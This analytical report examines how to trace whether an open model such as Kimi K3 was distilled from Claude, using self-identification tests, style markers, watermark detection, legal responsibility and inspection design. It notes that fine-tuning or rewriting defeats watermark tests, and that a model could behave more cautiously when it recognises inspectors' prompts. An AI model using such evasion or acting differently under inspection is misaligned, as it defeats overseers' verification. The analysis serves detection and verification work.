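A provider that can't block every sale of its answers may still be able to show later which models were trained on them. To trace Kimi K3 to Claude, for example, someone would have to show that Moonshot trained K3 on text Claude had written, and that K3 would be noticeably weaker without it. The first claim could be true even if the second is not. Anyone alleging unauthorised distillation would also have to show that Moonshot got the text by breaking Anthropic's terms, rather than from a website or someone else's dataset.

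### What the model calls itself

Soon after K3's launch in July 2026, a screenshot circulated in which the model introduced itself as Claude. The Insider reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then published an analysis in which K3 called itself Claude in 7 of 48 answers, or about 15%. Berczi and Kim (2026), in *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, report that Greenblatt's comparison models, Qwen and GPT, never did so in 48 answers each. Most of K3's claims to be Claude came in response to one wording of the question.

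Seven in 48 is compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 27%, and none in 48 with a rate of up to about 7%. K3 therefore probably differs from the other two, but the 15% depends on one wording, so it is a poor guide to how K3 usually behaves.

Berczi and Kim ran their own test on 17 July, and four of K3's ten answers identified it as Claude. By 20 July, none of 40 answers did. Berczi and Kim suspect that Moonshot had changed something on its servers. Because Moonshot has published the weights, researchers can now repeat the test without using those servers.

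Greenblatt also wrote the beginning of K3's answer and let the model continue, a technique called prefilling. K3 then produced dated identifiers such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", which never appear in Claude models' descriptions of themselves. Customers' software uses these identifiers to select a model, so they appear in records of API traffic. That makes them better evidence of distillation than the name alone, but K3 could also have learned them from code that programmers publish. This identifier belongs to Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Even if K3 learned it from API records, the identifier does not support the White House's claim that Moonshot distilled the much newer Claude Fable 5.

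Models often get their own names wrong. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a March 2026 survey, put 56 queries to each of 102 models without hidden instructions, and 38 of the models named another model at least once. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so 77% of the time and Kimi K2.5, K3's predecessor, 39%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only when asked in Chinese. *Who do LLMs self-identify as* mentions cases of Claude claiming to be Qwen or DeepSeek, but few people take these as proof that Anthropic distilled either model.

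What a model calls itself, correctly or not, doesn't prove which model it learned from. A distiller can replace "Claude" with "Kimi" throughout the training data, so a model that names itself correctly may still have learned from Claude. Developers also train models not to claim to be ChatGPT, a common and embarrassing mistake among open-weight models. Greenblatt found that K3's hidden reasoning mentioned OpenAI as the creator it should not claim three times as often as it mentioned Anthropic. If Moonshot trained K3 mainly not to call itself ChatGPT, K3's remaining claims to be Claude may show only that Moonshot overlooked that name.

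### Resemblance in style and behaviour

A student model that imitates a teacher should reproduce some of the teacher's characteristic wording. Berczi and Kim counted a few such markers in answers to questions that offered the model a reward for lying. Claude, for example, often began its honest answers with a phrase such as "I want to be direct with you". The table gives the percentage of answers that contained each marker.

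| Marker | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.2, told it is Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "... with you" before an honest answer | 88 | 0 | 11 | 12 | 42 |
| "genuinely" | 92 | 37 | 56 | 28 | 69 |
| "I appreciate" | 1 | 0 | 21 | 11 | 61 |
| Em dash | 0 | 92 | 95 | 54 | 93 |

K3's style was not much like Claude's, and its punctuation matched GPT-5.2's. Telling K3 that it was Claude barely changed its style. Telling GLM-5.2 the same thing did change its style, but the imitation was exaggerated. "I appreciate" appeared in 61% of its answers, though Claude almost never used the phrase. Berczi and Kim conclude that GLM-5.2 had learned a stereotype of Claude, which could have come from either text about Claude or Claude's own answers.

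Similar behaviour does not identify a model's teacher either. On seven of eight personality measures, K3's answers were statistically indistinguishable from Claude's, but GLM-5.2's matched almost as well. GLM-5.2 lied much less when told it was Claude, but nearly any other assistant's name had the same effect. Many developers train their models to be polite, honest and cautious, so two such models will resemble each other whether or not one taught the other.

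These results don't clear Moonshot either. Berczi and Kim chose the markers by hand and call the analysis exploratory. Answers about coding or tool use contain few such phrases, and later training could have changed K3's tone. Greenblatt found that K3 talks about its values similarly to Claude, but that its hidden reasoning is closer to that of OpenAI's models. K3 may have had two teachers, or such comparisons may be too imprecise to identify any.

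Shared mistakes would be better evidence. Two models may both learn to use the word "genuinely", but they are unlikely to produce the same false quotation independently. Even a shared false quotation could come from a web page in both models' training data. No published study appears to have compared K3's mistakes with Claude's.

### Picking the likeliest teacher from a list

*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. The examiner has the student's weights and can query several candidate teachers, but doesn't need the training data. A program first generates inputs on which the student is confident. The examiner gives these to the student and each candidate, then names as the teacher the candidate whose outputs agree most closely with the student's.

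The method was tested on image models, not language models. With 100 generated images, it identified the right teacher from four candidates for up to 89% of the students trained on a simple set of pictures, compared with 25% for guessing. On a harder set with three candidates, it reached 79%, compared with 33% for guessing. For ten text-to-image models, it was right every time once it had 50 images to compare.

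This kind of test always picks the most similar candidate, even if the student had no teacher or its teacher is missing from the list. Shi and colleagues therefore also tried a yes-or-no version on 30 pairs of image-generating models, ten of them true teacher-student pairs. It was right about 86% of the time with 50 images. They don't report a false-positive rate, the share of unrelated pairs that the test wrongly matches, but their other scores imply roughly 13% with 50 images and about 25% with 100, both far too high to support an accusation.

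The method also became unreliable when matching the teacher counted for less than half of the student's training objective. A developer like Moonshot would probably combine a closed model's answers with a lot of other training data, so the teacher's influence could well fall below that level. Shi and colleagues did not extend the method to language models and leave that for future work.

### A watermark in the teacher's text

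A provider can watermark its model's answers to make them easier to recognise. It uses a secret key and the preceding text to make the otherwise random choices that go into each token. A customer sees nothing unusual, but someone who has the key can check whether the choices match it more often than they would by chance. A student model trained on enough of this text picks up a slight preference for the same choices.

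Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, developed a way to find that preference using only the suspect model's answers.

1. The examiner has the teacher answer 512 questions under the real key, and again under each of 999 decoy keys that the provider never used.
2. For each set of answers, the examiner calculates how the weights of a small unrelated model, the probe, would shift if it trained on them, and does the same for the suspect's answers.
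3. Any mathematical text shifts the probe in some of the same ways, so the examiner subtracts the shifts that ordinary models' answers have in common.
4. The examiner ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely their remaining shifts match the suspect's.

If the suspect never learned from the marked text, the real key is as likely to come in any position as a decoy. The probability of its doing at least this well by chance is

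p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high as the real key) / (number of decoys + 1).

If no decoy matches the suspect as well as the real key does, p is 1/1,000. If nine do, p is 10/1,000, or 1%.

Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 students from 24 open models, the largest with 8.2 billion weights, on about 1,900 worked mathematics solutions each. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test identified 79% of the students when the watermark depended on the shortest stretch of preceding text, and 45% when it depended on the longest. The best earlier test identified 29% and 1.3% in the same two cases. Most of the students the new test missed had failed to learn the mathematics. If a student trained on little else, the test can therefore detect distillation on a scale so small that a provider's account checks would easily miss it.

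The table shows how much tracing depends on the circumstances. It uses the longest stretch and a more lenient false-positive rate of 1%, so even a test with no ability to trace students would flag about 1% of them. The groups of students differ slightly between rows.

| Circumstances | Students identified (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard conditions | 99 |
| Teacher chose its words more predictably | 51 |
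| Student compressed to save memory | 99 |
| Student then trained by reinforcement learning on primary-school mathematics | 93 |
| Student then fine-tuned on unmarked mathematics in several languages | 4 |
| Student then fine-tuned on unmarked general reasoning | 1 |
| Examiner asked competition problems from another collection | 38 |
| Examiner asked primary-school problems | 10 |
| Examiner asked programming questions | 4 |

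Ordinary fine-tuning on unmarked text hid the watermark's signal almost completely. Developers normally fine-tune a model further before release, so they could hide the signal without intending to. Having another model rewrite the answers before training also hides it. The examiner also has to guess which subject the developer distilled. When 10% or less of the training examples carried the watermark, the test did no better than chance.

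However, the trace survived in the students' weights. An older test that uses the weights and the exact answers the student trained on still identified 95% to 100% of the students after further fine-tuning. Chang and colleagues treat this as an ideal case, since an outside examiner would not normally have those answers. But anyone can download an open model's weights, and a provider may have kept the answers it sold to the accounts it suspects. Providers may therefore be better able to trace a model than the black-box results suggest, though they wouldn't know which of those answers the developer had used.

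Watermark detection cannot settle the dispute over K3, which came out in July 2026. Chang and colleagues note that Anthropic watermarks text from the Claude models it has released since August 2026. Later Chinese models could carry the watermark if their developers trained them on these newer versions of Claude. But nobody has published detection rates for a student model of K3's size, which would have hundreds of times as many weights as the largest student in the experiment.

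### Matching the provider's logs

The provider's logs are the best evidence of who obtained the answers, though no provider has published an error rate for matching accounts to developers. A match could be wrong if, for instance, a developer's employee shared a reseller's account with strangers. Even a correct match doesn't show how the answers were used.

Barbero and colleagues' method of matching an open model's output to its training data might supply the missing step. A provider could compare a suspect model's output with the answers in its own logs. If the model repeated a long, unusual answer almost word for word, and the provider had sent that answer only to the suspected accounts, the model's developer would struggle to explain the match.

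Matches that close are probably rare. Barbero and colleagues found almost no memorised examples when they counted only near-identical wording. They found at least ten times as many when they compared meaning, which also matches passages that differ in wording or numbers. Comparing meaning is a sensible way to measure what a model remembers, but it is less useful for supporting an accusation, because two models may answer a common question similarly without either having copied the other.

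A provider could also use a different watermark key for a suspected group of accounts. If a student model carried the trace of that key, it would have trained on answers sold to those accounts, not just on Claude's text in general. Chang and colleagues did not test this, but it should work in principle because their method compares individual keys. The evidence would be less conclusive if the accounts belonged to a reseller whose honest customers had published some of the answers.

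### Innocent explanations

The false-positive rate of a watermark test measures only how often a model that did not learn from the teacher's text would test positive by chance. A positive result means that the student learned from that text, but the developer may have got it innocently.

The public web contains a lot of text written by AI models, as DeepSeek acknowledged in its account of R1. This could explain why a model knows Claude's name and some of its phrases. It is less convincing as a full explanation for K3, because Qwen and GPT presumably trained on much of the same web and did not call themselves Claude in Greenblatt's test. But their developers may have filtered their data or trained them more thoroughly to give the right name. Stray web pages are also unlikely to trigger a watermark test, since they would make up far less than 10% of the training material.

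Purchased and licensed datasets are harder to rule out. Collections of Claude's reasoning reportedly circulate on Hugging Face with no clear origin. A developer might also pay a contractor for worked solutions that the contractor's staff had written with Claude without saying so. Such a dataset could consist almost entirely of Claude's text and leave as strong a trace as the developer's own distillation, even though the developer, while perhaps careless, had not opened any false accounts.

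A developer may also have distilled another student, which passed on some of what it had learned from the original teacher.

### A chain from Claude to a second open model

Claude, Kimi K2.5 and Inkling may form such a chain. Inkling, a Thinking Machines model, reportedly learned partly from K2.5, but it is not known whether Moonshot trained K2.5 on any of Claude's answers. If Moonshot did, Inkling may have learned something from Claude even if Thinking Machines never trained it on Claude's answers.

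Anthropic's logs could help establish the link between Claude and K2.5, but they would contain nothing about the link between K2.5 and Inkling. Moonshot might have no logs of that use either, because Thinking Machines could have run K2.5 on its own computers. The name Inkling gives itself wouldn't help much, because K2.5 gave another model's name in 39% of its answers in the March survey, so a student could learn to call itself Claude from K2.5 alone.

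A watermark would fade quickly from one model to the next. Suppose, using invented shares, that Claude had been watermarked, its answers made up 40% of K2.5's fine-tuning examples, and K2.5's answers made up 20% of Inkling's. K2.5 would pass on only a faint version of the watermark, but even at full strength, only 40% × 20% = 8% of Inkling's examples would in effect carry it, which is below the level at which Chang and colleagues' test found anything.

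Uncertainty also grows with each link in the chain. Investigators who were 80% sure of the first link and 95% sure of the second could be only 76% sure of both. They still wouldn't know whether a particular skill had come from Claude, because Moonshot's model might have learned chemistry from another source and only programming from Claude. With a third or fourth student, the question would become unanswerable unless the developers opened their training records.

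### How much proof is enough

A company needs very little proof to close an account, and patterns in its logs are enough. The customer has agreed to its terms, and the company can restore access if it is wrong. It doesn't have to show that anyone trained a model, since false identities or bulk collection already break the terms.

Sanctions do more damage, so they should require stronger evidence. To add a company to the US Entity List, officials need reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that it has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests or may do so. This standard is much lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and officials can rely on secret intelligence. If the government imposed sanctions for fraudulent access, logs and intelligence about who controlled the accounts could be enough. If it imposed them because Moonshot had trained K3 on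 Fable 5's answers, it would also need evidence about the training, such as internal messages or a list of the data.

A state that accuses another of breaking an agreement must convince people who can't see its intelligence. The International Court of Justice has required fully conclusive evidence for the gravest charges. But in the 1949 Corfu Channel case, about mines that damaged British warships in Albanian waters, the court accepted that a state may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence when the proof is in territory another state controls, provided the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt. An accuser could make the same argument about training records in Beijing or San Francisco, but the published evidence about K3 leaves plenty of room for doubt.

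A watermark could come closer to this standard if the provider deposited its key with a neutral body before the suspect model appeared. Otherwise, the accused state could object that the provider had tried thousands of keys and reported only the one that matched. The neutral body could also run the test and keep the key secret, since distillers could use a published key to remove the watermark.

The test would also have to be stricter. With 999 decoys, a model that wasn't distilled from the teacher has a one in a thousand chance of being flagged, so testing 10,000 such models would wrongly flag about ten. Reducing the risk to one in a million with a single key would take 999,999 decoys, and the teacher would have to generate about 512 million answers. Changing the key regularly would take the provider much less work. If a model were tested against two independent keys, each with a one in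 a thousand chance of wrongly flagging it, the chance that both would do so is also one in a million.

Even that would prove only that the student was trained on the teacher's text. To show that a dangerous skill came from the teacher, the accuser would need something like a second copy of the student trained without the teacher's answers, and only the developer is likely to have the data and computing power to make one.

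## Which state answers when the capability reappears abroad

Even conclusive proof that a dangerous capability had passed from a closed model to an open one would show only which companies were involved. A weapons-assistance prohibition would bind states, and under international law a state is not normally responsible for what private companies do. States have not yet agreed on such a prohibition, so its likely effect depends on the general law of state responsibility and on the existing weapons treaties, which negotiators would probably use as models.

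### When a company's act becomes the state's

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its Articles on State Responsibility (2001). The Articles are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them. A state is responsible if its own conduct breaks one of its international obligations. Its own conduct is mainly that of its organs, such as ministries, courts and police forces (Article 4). A company's conduct doesn't count as the state's merely because the company is registered there.

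A company's conduct does count as the state's if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8). When Nicaragua sued the United States over the contras, a rebel force the United States had heavily subsidized, the International Court of Justice refused to treat all the rebels' acts as American, because that would have required effective US control of the particular operations. Owning a company isn't enough either, unless the state uses its ownership to bring about the conduct in question.

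On the published evidence, Article 8 does not make China responsible for the alleged distillation. The American security agencies think the Chinese government was likely aware of it, but awareness does not amount to direction, and Reuters found no government document directing companies to distil American models.

A state also becomes responsible for private conduct if it later acknowledges and adopts that conduct as its own (Article 11). Iran did so when its leaders decided to maintain the occupation of the US embassy in Tehran, which militants had seized in 1979. According to the Commission's commentary, verbal approval is not enough. A ministry that defends distillation as a neutral technique therefore doesn't adopt whatever Moonshot or DeepSeek may have done.

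Article 4 could become more important if governments required developers to get a permit before publishing a model's weights, because the official who granted the permit would be acting for the state. A government that permitted the release of a model it knew to be dangerous would answer for its own decision.

Under Article 16, a state that helps another state break international law is responsible for that help if it knew the circumstances and was itself forbidden to commit the act. The commentary also requires that it intended to facilitate the wrongful act. Its help must contribute significantly but need not be essential. Iran made an accusation of this kind in 1984, when it protested that British aid to Iraq included chemical weapons. Britain denied the claim.

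Distillation fits Article 16 badly because the provider and, usually, the developer of the student model are companies rather than states. A government that publicly objects to distillation also clearly doesn't intend to help with it.

Most claims would therefore concern a state's own failure to act. In 1923 assassins in Greece killed the chairman and several members of a commission marking out the Albanian border. Jurists advised the League of Nations that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent it and catch the culprits, which is the idea behind due diligence.

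### Duties to succeed and duties to try

A state that promises a result breaks its promise if the result does not occur, however hard it tried. A duty of due diligence is less strict. The best-known judgment on it is the International Court of Justice's *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007), usually called *Bosnia v Serbia*.

The case covered the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica, which Bosnian Serb forces carried out. The Court did not treat the killings as Serbia's own acts or find Serbia complicit, but it held that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide. A state must use all means reasonably available to it to prevent genocide, and it is responsible if it manifestly failed to take measures within its power that might have helped.

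The duty begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. How much the state must do depends on how much it can influence the people involved. It can't excuse itself by proving that its own efforts would have failed, because several states acting together might have succeeded. But the Court awarded Bosnia no compensation for the failure to prevent the massacre, because nobody had shown that Serbia could have averted it.

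Some judges disagreed about how far the duty extends. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) records that Judge Skotnikov thought the majority's version hardly measurable in legal terms. He would have limited it to a duty of result in territory the state controls. Judge Tomka would have extended it to people abroad whom the state controls. On either view, a provider's state would have little or no duty regarding an independent developer in another country.

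The majority's standard is also lenient. Forlati observes in *The Legal Obligation to Prevent Genocide* that the Court held states responsible only for manifest breaches and declined to spell out what the duty requires. The Court warned that its reasoning did not automatically apply to every treaty with a duty to prevent something.

A second judgment, *Pulp Mills* (2010), is probably a better analogy for AI. Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised pulp mills on their shared river without properly consulting Argentina. The Court explained that due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules, enforce them vigilantly and monitor both private and public operators. If an industrial project may cause significant harm across a border, the state must also have the risk assessed beforehand.

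In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform and notify before it authorised the mills, even though Argentina failed to prove unlawful pollution. In *Bosnia v Serbia*, the Court held that a state breaks its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. An AI agreement modelled on that rule could not be enforced until somebody had used a model in an attack. An agreement modelled on *Pulp Mills* could require an assessment before a developer publishes the weights, while the developer can still withhold them if the result is bad.

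### Precedents in the weapons treaties

Under Article I(1)(d) of the Chemical Weapons Convention, each member state undertakes never to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the convention forbids. The word "anyone" covers private individuals as well as governments. The provision mentions neither knowledge nor intent, but some knowledge of the forbidden purpose is presumably required. Otherwise, the provision could cover an ordinary chemistry lesson that later helped someone make nerve gas, which would be hard to reconcile with Article XI's protection of the exchange of chemicals and scientific information for peaceful purposes.

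Article I binds states, and Article VII requires each member to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids to states, and to back this with criminal law. A state that passes such a law and enforces it seriously has normally done its duty, even if a company secretly breaks the law.

A Dutch case shows how a private supplier's liability can depend on what he knew. Frans van Anraat, a businessman, sold Iraq large quantities of thiodiglycol, a textile-industry chemical that can also be turned into mustard gas. Dutch courts convicted him of complicity in war crimes because he had known what Iraq would do with it. They acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors had not proved that he knew of any genocidal intent.

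A provider that sells harmless answers is in a very different position from van Anraat, because it may not know that a student model exists, let alone who will use it. The developer of an open-weight model does know that it is publishing the weights and that people can remove the refusals, and it may have measured the model's skill in chemistry. But it doesn't know of a particular person planning a particular weapon. No court appears to have decided whether such general knowledge is enough.

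The convention doesn't rely on knowledge alone; it also restricts trade in a list of chemicals that are useful for weapons, including thiodiglycol. Before a member exports some of these chemicals to a country outside the convention, it must obtain a certificate from that country's government stating how they will be used. An AI agreement could apply similar rules to a model's answers if negotiators could agree on a list of dangerous ones. But distillers mostly collect ordinary answers about programming, reasoning and science, so a list broad enough to cover distillation would restrict most of a provider's business.

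The Biological Weapons Convention's ban on assistance is narrower in one respect. Article III forbids a state to transfer biological weapons to any recipient, but mentions assistance only to states, groups of states and international organisations. Member states have since declared that the article covers recipients at every level, including within a country. Harmless answers are not agents, toxins or equipment, so selling them would not be a forbidden transfer. To call the sale forbidden assistance, an accuser would presumably have to show that the state itself had knowingly helped a weapons programme.

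Article IV is more demanding. Each member must take the measures necessary to "prohibit and prevent" the development of biological weapons on its territory or anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. An unenforced law would not satisfy the duty to prevent. But because the duty is limited to those places, a provider's state would have no obvious duty under Article IV to stop a foreign user of a foreign model.

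Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) binds every UN member state, including those outside the two conventions. States must not support private groups that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must outlaw assistance to them. They must also control "related materials", including through export rules and checks on the final user. The resolution defines these as materials, equipment and technology that could be used for such weapons and that fall under a relevant treaty or arrangement or appear on a national control list.

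A state may therefore be able to regulate model weights by putting them on its list. Ordinary answers about programming or school chemistry would not qualify at present. A state might still fail in its duties under the resolution if it knew that a provider was selling listed weapons technology through an API and did nothing.

None of these instruments covers cyberattacks, where the evidence about open-weight models is strongest. In 2015 experts from 20 governments proposed norms for conduct online, and the UN General Assembly then called on states to follow them. Under these norms, states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for wrongful acts online, and should seek to prevent malicious tools from spreading. The norm on malicious tools comes close to covering a published model that can write exploits, but the norms are voluntary.

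### One chain through four states

Suppose a provider in state A refuses every request for help with weapons. A reseller in state C opens accounts under false names and sells access to a developer in state B. The developer collects five million harmless answers on chemistry and programming, trains a student model on them and publishes its weights. A man in state D downloads the model, trains away its refusals and gets useful help making nerve gas. All four states have promised that AI systems under their jurisdiction will not help anyone make such weapons.

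The table shows what each state would owe under three readings of that promise.

| State | Must secure the result | Must take reasonable measures | Must not assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (provider) | Has kept its promise, because the provider's model gave no forbidden help | Make the provider refuse weapons requests and, if the risk is foreseeable, look for bulk collection | Has not assisted unless its officials knowingly helped |
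| C (reseller) | Has probably kept its promise, because the reseller runs no model | Act against the reseller once it knows, or should know, what the reseller does | Has not assisted unless its officials knowingly helped |
| B (developer) | Has broken its promise only if the promise covers publishing a model | Have the model assessed before release and stop a dangerous release | Forbid developers to help weapon-makers knowingly |
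| D (user) | Has broken its promise, because the copy that helped was running there | Outlaw the weapon, control ingredients and investigate suspects | Forbid and prosecute such help, as well as the user's own crime |

The student model's developer in B supplied the file, but the copy that helped with the nerve gas ran on a computer in D. On the strict reading, the promise covers only AI systems under a state's jurisdiction, so D is responsible and B is not. This is perverse because D would have to supervise every private computer in the country, while B, which could have stopped the release, would have no obligation. Negotiators could avoid this by making the agreement regulate publication as well.

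They could also widen the promise to cover any help that derives from a state's models. A would then be responsible for every model distilled from its provider's model, and for every model distilled from those. No government could keep that promise while its companies sold their models' answers to the public, so the promise would amount to a ban on selling them.

The second reading, which requires reasonable measures, divides responsibility more sensibly. B owes the most because it has authority over the developer before publication. A has authority over the provider, but the provider's harmless answers are only part of what goes into the student model, and the developer can get similar answers elsewhere. C may not know what the reseller is doing until another government tells it. D has to deal with the person who wants the weapon, as it would if he had used a textbook. Each state's duty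 would also depend on its means, so a poor country would owe less monitoring than a rich one.

State A could not excuse its inaction by arguing that the developer would have found another teacher model. The International Court of Justice rejected a similar defence in *Bosnia v Serbia*. But the argument would help State A contest a claim for compensation, because the victims would have to show that its measures would have averted the harm.

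Under the third reading, much depends on who the developer is. If a government laboratory in B had published the model, the publication would be B's own act. B might then have assisted the user directly, although establishing this would still require proof that B knew enough about the danger.

If B never joined the agreement, it would not have breached it by allowing the release, because a treaty can't impose duties on a state that has not accepted it. B would still be bound by Resolution 1540 and any other weapons treaty it had joined. A would still have to take reasonable measures, and other members would probably press it to do more, since no other member could influence what the developer received.

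### What the September advisory changes

The NSA, CISA and FBI are organs of the United States, so their knowledge counts as the state's. Since 8 September 2026, the United States has been unable to claim ignorance of bulk collection or of resellers who hide their customers' identities. If a duty of due diligence had been in force, this knowledge would have required the United States to do more. It could not establish assistance under Article 16, because knowing about these practices does not show an intention to help.

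An accuser could also point to the countermeasures that the agencies recommended to American companies, since the United States evidently considered them reasonable. The United States might struggle to explain why it left them voluntary, because *Pulp Mills* requires a state to monitor private operators and enforce its rules.

However, a weapons-assistance prohibition would concern the danger of weapons, and the agencies presented distillation mainly as a threat to American technological leadership. A state could know that answers leave the country in bulk without knowing that they help someone build a weapon. Other findings supply part of that knowledge. CAISI, also a US government body, took part in the tests in which Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a small company's network. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that harmless answers could pass on some skill in hazardous chemistry.

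A court could reasonably conclude from all this that the United States should know of a serious possibility. It would be harder to conclude that the United States had to cut off sales, since nobody has measured how much of K3's skill came from American models. Notice of that possibility would probably require the government to investigate first. It could commission the experiment that compares two copies of one model, one trained with a closed model's answers and one without. If it refused to investigate, it would have difficulty pleading ignorance later, because the duty also covers what a state should have known.

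The advisory also puts China on notice of the allegations. Beijing calls them groundless, but it can presumably obtain the training records that could confirm or refute them. A duty of due diligence would require it to investigate specific, credible claims about a dangerous model. The impossible dates in the advisory would give it some grounds to ask Washington for better evidence.

State C could do little with a general warning about resellers; it would need names and account records from A. In *Corfu Channel*, the Court held Albania responsible for failing to warn Britain about the mines, although a third state had laid them. By analogy, a state that learned of a dangerous capability in a model published from its territory might have to warn other states. The American agencies call for sharing information with allied nations, but state D, where the man lives, might not be an ally.

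### How domestic rules treat the link

American export law is most relevant before a model becomes public. The Export Administration Regulations generally exempt software and technology that anyone can obtain without restriction. In January 2025, the government added control 4E091 on the weights of the most powerful closed models, which also exempted published weights. According to the National Law Review, the government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the wider rule containing 4E091, and formally removed the control in November 2026. Other controls may still apply in particular cases.

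Access through an API is different because the customer receives only answers, not the program. American officials have generally not treated letting someone use software remotely as exporting it. An answer could still count as an export if it contained controlled technical information, such as certain details of weapons production. Americans also need a licence to provide a service that they know may help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons abroad. Being aware of a high probability counts as knowing, but ordinary sales of harmless answers would rarely meet that standard.

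The US government can go further, as its temporary restriction on Claude Fable 5 showed. The new chip rule also covers computing power that a Chinese company obtains through an intermediary. The rule could apply if the developer in B rented enough processors through C, but it would not apply to buying Claude's answers through the same reseller.

New York came closest to writing distillation into a safety law. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, originally counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that this applied if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. The act defined knowledge distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities.

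According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the governor signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that removed that clause. When the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, it will define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The amendments also removed a ban on deploying models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, leaving mostly duties to publish and report.

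The original clause would have covered less than it seems. By the earlier estimates, buying 32 billion tokens of answers and training a model like DeepSeek's V3 on them would cost roughly $332,000, about a fifteenth of the $5 million threshold. Outsiders also couldn't be sure that Kimi K3 was "smaller" than Claude, because Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models. Even so, the clause was based on the fact that a model could be dangerous because of its teacher, while the amended definition is based only on how much computing went into the model.

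The European Union also uses computing power to presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations in training, above which the developer must assess and reduce the risks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer that trains on AI-generated data that is not publicly accessible must count the computing used to generate that data, including any data it discarded. A developer that generated 100 answers and kept the best ten would count the computing used for all 100.

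The guidelines exclude the computing used to train the teacher, which is usually by far the larger amount. They also exclude the computing used to generate publicly accessible data. The computing behind the same answers can therefore count if a developer collects them through an API but not if it finds them in a public dataset.

For most distillers, the answers would barely change the total. The standard estimate for training is

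C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is the number of operations, P the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. V3 uses about 37 billion weights for each token and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. Generating text takes roughly 2 × P operations per token. If the teacher used 500 billion weights at a time, an invented figure, 32 billion tokens of answers would take 3.2 × 10²² operations, or about 0.3% of the threshold.

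A distiller would also struggle to make this calculation properly, because the Commission expects estimates to be accurate within 30% and a customer of a closed model doesn't know how many weights the model uses. The guidelines don't bind companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and this power may be more useful against a capable student model trained with little compute.

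### Contracts, property and treaties

If the reseller in C broke the provider's terms, the provider could sue it for breach of contract. To sue the developer in B, the provider would need a contract with the developer or some other legal claim, such as fraud. The provider might win damages or an order to stop in either case, but this would not remove the weights from the computer in D.

To bring a claim under intellectual-property law, the provider would have to show that the developer had taken something the law protects, such as a trade secret. This would normally be a dispute between the two companies. Members of the World Trade Organization must give foreign companies legal means to protect their trade secrets, so B might break an international duty if its courts refused to hear such a case at all, but not merely because a company in B had distilled a model.

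Under a weapons-assistance prohibition, one state would bring a claim against another over what the second state did about a dangerous capability. The second state could be at fault for letting a developer publish a model even if the developer had honestly bought every answer used to train it. If a developer used thousands of false accounts to train a harmless translation program, the closed model's provider would have a good claim for breach of contract, but no state would have a claim under the prohibition.

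B could not defend itself by showing that its own law allowed the conduct, because under Article 3 of the Commission's Articles, whether a state has broken an international duty is a question of international law. The distinction between domestic and international law also limits how A may respond. A state wronged by another state may take countermeasures, which are steps that would otherwise break its own obligations, such as suspending part of a treaty. The reseller's broken contract would not entitle A to take countermeasures against B or C.

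## What a compliance check could certify

States that agreed to a weapons-assistance prohibition would want inspectors to check that the others were complying. For a state whose companies sell access to closed models, the agreement could define compliance in four ways.

1. Its companies' models give no prohibited help.
2. Its companies also take reasonable care against unauthorised distillation.
3. No dangerous capability that inspectors can trace to its companies' models reappears elsewhere without safeguards.
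4. The state answers only for models that developers release from its own territory.

An inspector would need different evidence for each one, and a state could pass one and fail another on the same facts.

### What a pass would prove

Under the first definition, the inspector would ask a provider's model for prohibited help and record whether it refused. The requests should come from ordinary accounts, because a dishonest provider that recognised an inspector's prompts or network address could make the model more cautious for those requests. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out this weakness in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* and add that an inspector can't use public access to test models a company doesn't offer to the public. The inspector would therefore also have to visit the provider and read a sample of real conversations.

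If the model refused all 3,000 of the inspector's requests, the inspector could be 95% confident that it complies with no more than about one in a thousand requests of that kind. At that rate, someone who tried 1,000 variations would still have a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. A pass would show that the model rarely gives the kinds of help the inspector thought to ask for, but it would not cover the harmless answers that another developer can train on.

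The second definition adds the provider's account checks, its detection of bulk collection and its supervision of resellers. The measures the American security agencies recommended in September could serve as a first checklist. But a checklist shows only that the defences exist, so inspectors should also run a mock campaign. They could open a few hundred accounts, some through resellers, try to collect 100,000 answers and count how many they get before the provider stops them. A pass would prove that the defences worked against a campaign of that design. A real distiller could still buy conversation logs from an honest customer, or collect so few answers that no detector would flag them.

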